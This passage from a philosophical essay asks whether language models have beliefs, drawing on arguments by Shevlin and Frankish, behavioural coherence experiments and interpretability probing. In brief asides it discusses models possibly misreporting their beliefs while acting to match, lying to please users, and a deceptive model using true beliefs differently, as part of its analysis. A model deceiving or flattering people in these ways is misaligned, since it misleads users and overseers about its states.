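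The superfluity argument works only if explaining a model's answer by text prediction competes with explaining it by belief, and is the better explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the two usually compete. We can explain a driver's turn both by her brain cells and by her belief, without having to choose. They also doubt that text prediction is the better explanation. It would explain any answer equally well, so we can't use it to predict which answer the model will give. But if we say the model believes the bridge is closed, we can predict that it will recommend the tunnel.

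Some explanations of how a program works do undermine the claim that it has beliefs, however. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each message for keywords and ranked them. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it chose "father" over "everybody" and printed a stock reply such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Once we know this, we have no reason to think it believed anything about anyone's father. But we can know that a language model multiplies matrices without knowing whether it is matching keywords or doing something much more complicated with information about the bridge. To explain a belief away, critics need to describe the mechanism in enough detail to show that nothing in it plays the belief's role.

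Training is a better reason to doubt what models say about themselves. People often write "I believe" and "I feel", so a model trained on their writing will produce these phrases whether or not it believes or feels anything. Shevlin thinks this objection, which concerns where the behaviour came from, is harder to answer than the observation that a model predicts tokens. That observation just describes the same system at another level. In an Anthropic experiment, a Claude model running an office vending machine said that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Such claims are poor evidence about a model's states, but that doesn't show that the model has no beliefs. If it used the information about the bridge to plan a trip, that would still be evidence that it believed the information.

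Only the exclusion argument denies belief outright, and it needs a premise about what belief requires. Critics have proposed several requirements, including contact with the world, suitable intentions, a body, and a history of learning to understand other speakers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that cognitive scientists haven't agreed that such conditions are necessary. It is also often unclear whether models fail to meet them. For example, a model may learn to represent what readers want while learning to write answers that people prefer. This reply leaves the exclusion argument unproven but doesn't refute it.

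### Role-play and minimal agents

Shevlin uses the name "mindless machines" for the framework on which models have no mental states and it is inappropriate to speak as if they did. A more relaxed view starts from a 2023 proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues to treat a chatbot's talk of beliefs and goals as role-play, so that people could use ordinary psychological terms to predict the chatbot's behavior without mistaking it for a person. Shanahan and colleagues avoided strong claims about what mental states models really have. Shevlin considers a bolder version, the "mere roleplayers" framework, on which the character's beliefs are useful fictions and nothing else in the system has beliefs.

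Shevlin's main objection is that fiction normally has an author or an actor with real beliefs. When an improvising actor plays an angry man, we can predict the character because the actor knows how angry people behave. If nothing in a language model believes anything, it is harder to explain why the character behaves so consistently. One answer is that the model combines fragments of human writing, as in the Surrealist game where each player adds to a picture after seeing only part of it. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models that changed their tone and personality unpredictably, but not for systems that pursue a task and take account of new information. His objection is reasonable, but it shows only that something in the system must keep track of the facts and use them, and whether that amounts to belief still depends on the theory.

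He therefore takes seriously a third framework, on which language models are "minimal cognitive agents" with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. Language models more plausibly have these states than nausea, because our concept of nausea is tied to particular bodily mechanisms, while our concept of belief depends less on how a system works. He compares this to our saying that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. On this framework, belief also has several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how widely the system can use it in inference. A chess computer's states guide only its moves, whereas a language model can combine information on almost any subject.

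Grzankowski and colleagues defend a similar position, which they call modest inflationism. They think people's widespread tendency to credit chatbots with beliefs is some evidence that the concept of belief applies to them, unless there is good reason to think otherwise. It isn't strong evidence, because people reacted in much the same way to ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which Grzankowski and colleagues describe as a broad defence of AI cognition that takes no position on consciousness.

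To avoid depending on one theory of human belief, Grzankowski and colleagues define "F-belief", named after Fodor. A system has an F-belief if it meets the representationalist requirement, with everyday psychology defining the causal role. Human belief may involve more, such as feelings or self-awareness, but they regard F-belief as a real mental state. Unlike belief\*, it requires a certain kind of internal state. Block's machine would apparently have many beliefs\*, since its replies would fit every condition on Schwitzgebel's list, but it would have no F-beliefs. Tests of what a language model says and does can therefore establish that it has a belief\*, but can only provide evidence that it has an F-belief.

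## Testing language models by what they say and choose

If a language model believes that a patient is probably ill, its answers to different questions about her should fit together. The model should give a high probability of illness when asked, recommend a test, and accept a bet that she is ill if the odds are good enough. Smolin and Wilder tested for this consistency by asking whether an observer could infer a degree of belief from some of a model's answers about a case and use it to predict the others.

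### One hidden number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, which is small and fairly weak, to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each domain had its own unknown:

- *Kidney disease.* The model read a patient's profile from a US health survey, with details such as age, smoking and diabetes. It had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
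- *Werewolf.* In this party game, players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model read a transcript of a game, along with what one innocent player privately knew, and had to judge whether a certain other player was a werewolf.
- *Social science.* The model read a description of a survey experiment and had to judge whether the average result would be higher in one condition than in the other.

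For each case, the model answered 16 separate prompts, writing out its reasoning before each answer. One prompt asked for a probability as a number. Two asked for it more roughly, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" or as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. In the medical domain, one of them simply asked whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 came in four sets of three, and each set posed the same problem in three ways. Here is one set:

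- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.

By the rule for the driver's bets, this bet is worth taking when the degree of belief *p* is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent. The costs give the same threshold, because the expected cost is 4*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it, and these are equal when *p* is 0.2.

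| Degree of belief | Expected gain from the bet | Expected cost without screening | Expected cost with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | +0.50 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

A model that chose only by expected points and costs would answer no to all three prompts at 0.15 and yes to all three at 0.30. The other sets used thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent.

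Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The chance that the model says yes to a prompt depends on *z* as follows:

logit(chance of yes) = *α* + *β* × logit(*z*), where *β* is greater than 0.

The logit of a probability *x* is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). It is 0 when *x* is one half and rises with *x*. The values of *α* and *β* depend only on the prompt, and *z* depends only on the case. Together, *α* and *β* set the prompt's threshold, which is the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely. The value of *β* also determines how sharply the answer changes around that threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and *β* is 1, the model answers yes 41 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.15 and 63 per cent when *z* is 0.30. If *β* is 10 instead, the figures are 3 per cent and more than 99 per cent.

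Without a restriction like this, calling *z* a belief would mean very little, because one number can encode any set of answers. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the number 0.1011000110101 records 13 decisions. An observer with the key could recover all of them, but the number would be unrelated to how likely the disease was. Requiring *β* to be positive excludes such codes, since a higher *z* must then make yes more likely on every decision prompt.

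Wilder points out on his blog that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, he concludes that an observer has to assume something about what is rational. The assumption here is modest, since a model can be erratic and still satisfy the equation.

The decisions alone wouldn't determine the scale of *z*, just as bets alone couldn't distinguish Anna from Ben. Smolin and Wilder set the scale by assuming that the model's numerical reports equal *z* on average. If all of a model's reports were too low, the estimates of its beliefs would be too low as well.

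### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated *α* and *β* from about 80 per cent of the cases and made predictions for the rest. For each new case, the observer saw only the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, or saw only the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They measured success by concordance. If the model chose to screen one patient but not another, the prediction is right about that pair when it gave the first patient the higher chance of screening. Concordance is the share of such pairs ordered correctly, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

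Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. Weaker models scored much lower, and their choices depended only loosely on *z*. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, gave almost the same predictions.

The observer could also predict answers to kinds of prompts that were not used in the estimates. For example, Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to thresholds and costs, then used it to predict bets. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and then changed both the kind of prompt and the domain at once. In these tests they used the threshold that the instructions implied, not one estimated from the model's past answers. Predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for weaker ones.

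For the best models, the single numerical report predicted nearly as well as all the other answers together, achieving over 90 per cent of their performance above chance. For instance, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, a report that gave 0.87 would achieve 0.37/0.40, or about 92 per cent. This makes it reasonable to ask a strong model directly for its degree of belief, at least on questions like these.

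Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Such framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose thresholds were also closest to the ones in their instructions.

Language models can still give inconsistent answers when asked to choose between options and to price them. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In one example, one sales lead has an 80 per cent chance of bringing in a $300 job, and another has a 20 per cent chance of a $1,400 job. A model recommends calling the first but, in a separate session, puts a higher price on the second. The expected values are $240 and $280, so the pricing is easier to defend than the recommendation. But the prompt states the probabilities, so the model may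 have the same beliefs in both sessions and be inconsistent about what the outcomes are worth.

High concordance is a fairly lenient standard. A hospital's risk formula that added points for age and diabetes would get a perfect score if someone attached thresholds to it, and few people would say the formula believes anything about the patients. Dennett might credit it with very simple beliefs, as he did the thermostat. Unlike the formula, the models could also use the same information correctly when the instructions changed from a threshold to a bet, and they did so for patients, werewolves and experiments. But all 16 answers about a patient concern a single yes-or-no question, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would also infer that a patient with kidney disease should avoid certain painkillers.

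### Reports and actions that don't match

Other researchers have found much less coherence. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One test used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising degrees of belief by which someone's confidence in a model's ability fell from 60 to 27 per cent after a failed test.

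Pal and colleagues showed models part of a patient's record and asked whether the patient was diabetic, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new details would be with and without diabetes, so they could calculate what the second answer should have been. The actual second answer typically differed from the calculated one by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and by about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer, given with the full record, was a worse guide to the real diagnosis than the first.

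These figures may not measure degrees of belief very well. The models had to answer with a single letter, T or F, and Pal and colleagues used the probability of T as each model's confidence. But someone who is 70 per cent sure that a patient is diabetic would answer T every time, not 70 per cent of the time. The models also could not write out any reasoning. Pal and colleagues tried asking for a number instead, but the models often refused to give one.

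Their betting test is harder to explain away. They asked models how likely future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and then invited them to bet at the market's odds. Suppose a model puts an event at 60 per cent and the market puts it at 80. Betting against the event costs 20p and pays £1 if it doesn't happen. The model should take that bet, because it is worth 40p by the model's own estimate. No model bet on the side implied by its estimate more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often chose the other side in more than half their bets. Most of the models could bet correctly on a coin toss, so a failure to understand betting doesn't fully explain the results.

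This may be because the models learned from the odds, which they saw only after giving their reports. The prompt also told them that the market was fair. But if the market put an event at 80 per cent, a model that moved from 60 to 70 should still bet against it. A model that moved all the way to 80 would have no reason to prefer either side. Yet the models mostly kept betting in the same direction when Pal and colleagues told them to value their winnings differently. Something fairly stable seems to have guided the bets, and it wasn't what the models had reported.

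Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. By one measure of confidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on a set of factual questions, meaning that the more confident it was in an answer, the more likely it was to give it up.

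In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), including Wilder, used newer models and didn't require bets to match reports exactly. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout four medical tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and diabetes. The model reported the probability that a patient had the condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

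If the report captures what the model believes, the decision shouldn't reveal anything more about the patient. Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients but diagnoses it in only 20 of them. If those 20 turn out to have it more often than the others, the model used information that it left out of its reports. Every combination of model and task failed this test to some degree, but the failures were small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. For these two models, knowing the decision as well as the report reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by only about 5 or 6 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

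Decisions should also move in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. They clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to in only one, Llama 4 Scout's diagnosis of fever cases. Yamin and colleagues could run these tests without knowing a model's preferences. They assumed only that the value of a decision depends on the decision and on whether the patient is really ill, not on the profile given to the model. This assumption rules out the empty explanation that the model prefers whatever decision it makes for each profile.

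A model can act on its reports and still break the rules of probability. Its probability that a patient is ill should be the average of its probabilities for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely it thinks the patient is to smoke. If it gives 40 per cent for smokers, 10 per cent for non-smokers and a 30 per cent chance that the patient smokes, its overall figure should be 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 per cent. The models usually departed from such averages much more than an ordinary statistical predictor did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not always do well here. This seems a weak reason to deny that they have beliefs, because the driver's belief about the bridge can guide her choice of route even if she is bad at averaging probabilities.

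Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways in which models can take account of evidence. Some came close to applying Bayes' theorem, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks. Chen and colleagues explain that this indicates the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately. If the driver overestimates how strongly a queue at the tunnel indicates that the bridge is closed, applying the theorem exactly will make her too confident, and she may do better by changing her mind slowly.

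Pal and colleagues found the reverse on diabetes. For every model except GPT-4o, the figure they calculated with the theorem predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own second answer. So a departure from the theorem may be a useful correction or a mistake, and its size alone doesn't show which.

### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the standards the researchers used. Suppose a model reports probabilities of 10, 25 and 40 per cent for three patients. Its instructions are to screen anyone at or above 20 per cent, but it screens only the third. Its decision about the second patient contradicts its report. Yet its concordance is perfect, because the patient it screens has the highest reported probability. Smolin and Wilder's equation would fit its choices with a threshold of about 30 per cent. They think this describes some of the weaker models,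 whose actions vary with a degree of belief that isn't stored as a probability. Similarly, a person may reliably carry an umbrella on wetter-looking days but give poor answers when asked for the chance of rain.

The same difference in standards matters when researchers compare separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities models gave in separate conversations often broke exact rules, though stronger models mostly obeyed them within a single conversation. If a model gives an event 62 per cent in one conversation and its negation 40 per cent in another, the figures add up to 102 instead of the required 100. But an error of that size would hardly affect its ranking of patients. Coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence of a stable belief than coherence across conversations, because the model can read its earlier answers and make the new ones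 fit.

The models and prompts also differed. Pal and colleagues tested models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Smolin and Wilder's strongest models were from the later GPT-5.6 family. Coherence generally rose with capability in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a similar trend in how models respond to evidence. Reasoning probably matters as well. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that models updated poorly when they answered without reasoning, and the models in the diabetes test also answered without reasoning.

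Smolin and Wilder's models responded to evidence in the sense that they gave different answers for different profiles. But no profile changed partway through, so a model could do very well on their test and still revise its beliefs badly. The betting results also remain a problem. Repeating the betting test with the newer models would show whether their bets now follow their reports when those reports differ from the market.

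None of the studies can rule out that a model misreports its beliefs and chooses actions to match the false reports. Yamin and colleagues say that passing their tests is closer to failing to disprove a model's report than to proving that the model believes it.

### Frankish's chat game

In all these experiments, the model's decisions were words. A model that recommends screening doesn't order a blood test, and nothing happens to it if it loses a bet. Frankish argues that for this reason we should credit chatbots with many beliefs but almost no desires. He deliberately adopts Dennett's generous standard, which judges attributions of beliefs and desires by how well they predict behavior.

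Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that the town had emotional significance for him. Frankish then asked where Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, and it again answered Berdychiv. He argues that the only practical way to predict these answers is to attribute to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. On the same grounds, he would credit it with millions of other beliefs. In another trial, however, ChatGPT said that the wedding took place in Paris.

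Beliefs don't lead to action without desires. On Dennett's approach, an interpreter attributes the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform, warn and comfort each other because they are social creatures who depend on cooperation. A chatbot has no such needs, so Frankish sees no reason to say that it wants to inform anyone. He compares it to a chess computer. The simplest desire that makes sense of the computer's moves is a desire to play chess, rather than to have fun or pass the time.

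The chatbot's equivalent is what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction or verse. On his account, ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it wanted to play this game and believed that saying so was a good move. It believed the move was good because it believed that Balzac was married there. So its only intentional actions are moves in the game, and it never really advises or warns anyone. Chatbots are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with plenty of beliefs but only one basic desire.

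An obvious objection is that we could explain human conversation in the same way. Frankish replies that we might, if talking were all that people did. But what they say is connected with everything else they do, and we have to attribute many more desires to them to predict all of that.

A chatbot's lack of needs can't be enough to show that it has no wish to inform people. A chess computer has no needs either, but Frankish still attributes a desire to it because doing so helps to predict its moves. His better argument is that attributing such a wish to the chatbot wouldn't improve our predictions, because a skilled player of the chat game and someone sincerely trying to inform us would write the same things. That seems right for a short conversation about Balzac.

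The argument also does little to weaken the case that models have beliefs. A model in Smolin and Wilder's experiment needs some estimate of how likely the disease is, whether it wants to win points, help the patient or just answer as instructed. But if it is only playing the chat game, its beliefs have a narrower role than the driver's, because they affect only what it writes.

The beliefs attributed to a language model might be about sentences rather than about Balzac, such as the belief that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to write in certain places. Frankish suspects that the two descriptions would predict the same behaviour, and on his view they would then differ only in wording. A representationalist would not accept this so quickly, because two internal states could produce the same answers while representing different things.

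Frankish thinks that people also use sentences to reason about what to do. For example, someone accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, so she stops eating the crackers. This explicit reasoning depends on simpler abilities, shared with other animals, that help people decide what to pursue and when to act. He compares a language model to a penthouse without the floors below, because the model produces explicit reasoning but doesn't use its conclusions.

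### Agents that carry out long tasks

AI agents act on their conclusions. A coding agent may conclude that a test is failing because a file has the wrong name, rename the file and run the test again. Its commands are text, but they change things outside the conversation, and the results affect what it does next. Frankish limits the chat game to producing replies, so it has no such moves. He treats people differently because their words are connected with the rest of their behaviour, and that reason therefore applies to agents to some extent.

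He could extend the game so that the agent's only desire is to follow its instructions. But to predict which file it will open, we would still have to attribute many subordinate desires to it, such as wanting the test to pass, along with beliefs about the code. We could say much the same of a conscientious employee whose only aim at work was to do as she was told.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard coding agents as striking new evidence, but they have three reservations.

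The agent's apparent desires come from its users' instructions. This is a better reason to doubt that it has desires of its own than to doubt that it has beliefs. An ambulance driver gets her destination from a dispatcher, but her beliefs about the roads still determine how she gets there.

One objection to attributing beliefs to agents is that they start each session from nothing, so they don't build up a set of beliefs over time as a person does. But some agents, like those in Smallville, keep written memories, and a belief doesn't have to last long to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves point out that people also forget beliefs, and that a model can learn from new information during a session even if it loses that information afterwards.

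*Training produces shallow dispositions.* Raphaël Millière argues that current methods give models tendencies that depend on the prompt, instead of an ability to weigh one consideration against another. An agent's apparent goals may then be a patchwork from its training, its developer's instructions and its user's requests. This is the most serious of the three, because inferring beliefs from actions requires the agent's goals to stay fairly constant.

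Newer evidence on stability is mixed. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question many times, but that models trained further on a narrow task often did, taking incompatible positions on topics such as AI safety. Further training can apparently destroy the stability of a strong model's answers. Stable answers also don't guarantee stable conduct. For example, the reminder about scope that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within a few turns.

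Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to defend belief in models whose behaviour is unstable. One is to treat each session as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The other is to say that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its inconsistent statements are lies. The second explanation could be true, but it needs independent evidence, since otherwise any contradiction could count as a lie. If the goal is to please the user, for instance, the model's statements should change with what each user wants to hear.

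Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions, and they say an important next step is to test whether beliefs predict behaviour as well in other tasks. Betting over a season would be a natural task to study. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) describes KellyBench, in which the company General Reasoning had eight leading AI systems bet through a simulated Premier League season, using detailed data on teams and past matches. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money. Their losses don't show that they lacked beliefs, because a gambler who trusts bad tips also loses. Comparing each system's estimates with its stakes, match by match, would be more informative. If the stakes rose and fell with the estimates all season, including when a key player's injury changed the estimates, the system would have acted on its beliefs even while losing.

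## Looking inside a model for states that work as premises

The degrees of belief in Smolin and Wilder's experiment are numbers that an observer infers from a model's answers. The experiment doesn't show that the model computes any such number, let alone uses it to decide. Similarly, a driver who takes the tunnel out of habit and one who takes it because she believes the bridge is closed might make identical trips for months. If we could change only the state in the second driver's head that represents the bridge as closed, she would go back to using the bridge, stop warning her friends and expect the bakery to be busy. The first driver may have no single state that makes all these differences.

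Researchers can record a language model's activations, alter a few of them, rerun the same text and see what changes. Representationalists want such evidence because they think beliefs are internal representations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) adds a practical reason. Bets and rewards are poor ways to find out what a model believes, because it can't collect its winnings and may not want them, but researchers can inspect its internal workings far more closely than anyone can inspect a brain.

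### Four conditions on a belief-like state

Researchers often train a probe to read a model's activations. The probe receives the activations but not the sentence that produced them. Suppose the activations at some point in a network were just two numbers, *a* and *b*. Training on many examples might give a probe for truth the rule "true if 2*a* − *b* is above 0". A sentence with activations (3, 1) scores 5, so the probe labels it true. One with activations (1, 4) scores −2, so the probe labels it false. Real activations run to thousands of numbers, but many probes use a simple rule like this one.

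Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the probe's readings should mostly be right on settled questions the model ought to know about. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to the principle of charity, where an interpreter of an unknown language starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's 2023 truth probes seemed to pass, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about chance.

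*Coherence* requires a probe's readings to be consistent with one another. If a probe labels "Paris is in France" true, it should label "Paris is not in France" false, and it should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same label. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to build a probing method that needs no list of right answers, but its readings changed when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences using negation. A probe can also easily be coherent without tracking truth. For example, one that picked out whatever is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be almost perfectly coherent.

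*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for statements about cities, numbers and job applicants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found signs that, even among statements about cities, the direction in the activations that separates true from false differs between affirmative and negated sentences. Uniformity matters partly because it helps investigators. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently in each domain would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would lack a single belief-like representation.

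*Use* requires the model to rely on the state, as it would on a belief, when working out what to write. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. An investigator finds the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shifts them towards what the probe classifies as false. In the two-number example, this could mean changing (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which scores −5. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found something that the model doesn't use.

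Use is the most important condition for deciding whether a state works as a premise. An index of true sentences could score well on the other three conditions even if nobody reasoned from it. But use is also the hardest condition to test, because what a model should do after a change to the state depends on the model's goal. A model whose goal is to deceive needs true beliefs as much as an honest model does, but it would use them differently.

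### Information that a model carries but doesn't use

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet it mostly predicted legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, or about one square per board.

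This doesn't yet show that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, its activations might contain only the list of moves. The probe could have learned the rules during its own training and computed the position from those moves. Or the activations might contain the position, but in a form that Othello-GPT never uses.

Larger models do carry information that doesn't affect some of the tasks it is relevant to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, averaged over a thousand texts, to produce that word immediately or later. The strongest directions at any moment give a list of words the model is ready to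 use. Researchers can also swap two words by exchanging the strengths of their directions and changing nothing else.

Gurnee and colleagues gave a model short passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or notice whether the passage switched languages partway through. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it called the passage French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence in the middle. A probe that only detected "Spanish" would have worked equally well on every task and missed this difference.

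Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that a probe may mostly read a part of the activations that has less effect on the model's answer. The model had to infer an unstated intermediate step, such as a country, to answer a question. They built a probe for that step and split it into the part that the lens could express in words and the rest. The part in words accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest redirected the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when they prevented that swap from reintroducing the part in words.

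Another problem is that truth may coincide with other properties in the probe's examples. Most settled facts are also easy to check online and widely believed in the West. No collection of facts with all three properties can show which one the probe has found. The labels can also mislead in smaller ways. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that results for Othello change greatly when researchers classify the squares relative to the player whose turn it is rather than as black or white. A successful probe for "black" may therefore be a poor guide to the content of the network's own state.

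### Changing an intermediate step

Li and colleagues also edited Othello-GPT's activations to change the colour that the probe decoded for a square. The model's predictions changed to fit the new position, even when no legal game could have produced it. So the model was using the state that the probe had found. Goldstein and Levinstein add that, according to a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, some of Othello-GPT's skill comes from a collection of rules of thumb that it uses alongside its model of the board. The two findings are compatible, since a driver can know a town's layout and still make some turns out of habit.

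Researchers have observed a network change from memorising answers to computing them. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised its examples, which doesn't help with a sum it has never seen. With more training, it came to place the numbers on a circle and add them there. On a clock face, nine is at 270 degrees and five at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn and 60 degrees more, or two o'clock. A network can do this by multiplying, using the identity

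cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

For 270 and 150 degrees, the right-hand side is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees.

A network that has made this change can handle new sums. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that a researcher discovered the phenomenon after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday, and that the network usually becomes simpler as it changes, as if it were discarding its stored examples. This counts against the idea that training on examples can produce only a giant lookup table like Block's. But the network's ability to compute sums doesn't show that it has beliefs, since a pocket calculator can also compute them.

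The next experiment concerns a step that works much more like a premise. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin". The model could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

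1. They built a more readable copy of the model, with 30 million components called features, many of which responded to a recognisable concept. In the copy, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin".
2. They suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" left "Texas" almost unchanged, but the model no longer named a capital.
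3. They suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

The last result is hard to explain if the model only linked Dallas with Austin. In this context, the "Texas" features function as the premise that the state is Texas, because changing them changes the conclusion in the right way. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. They warn that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. Their work therefore shows that such reasoning occurs, but not how common it is.

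Gurnee and colleagues tested the same idea more systematically. One of their prompts asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens but not in the text, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, a swap produced the appropriate new answer 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step typically took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the swap worked only because the direction for "ant" contains a trace of "6", both should take effect at the same depth.

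A premise should also support more than one conclusion. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", the same change altered the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently. These success rates are modest, but a state that supports several different conclusions is much more like a belief than one that triggers a single response.

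Some of the swaps affected choices. In one experiment, a model read about a series of choices between A and B, ending with A, and whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and exchanging them reversed the choice in both cases. In another experiment, a model writing a couplet had planned "fight" as its rhyme and wrote "the coming fight". After a swap to "light", it wrote "the morning light", so the planned ending had also affected the word before it, which is a small piece of reasoning from an end to a means.

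Another experiment found a difference close to Stich's distinction between beliefs and the states that help the driver see depth. The model read text with lines of a fixed width. When it continued the text, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers made no difference. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and a swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model used information about line length in all these tasks, but the information became available as a premise only when a question required it.

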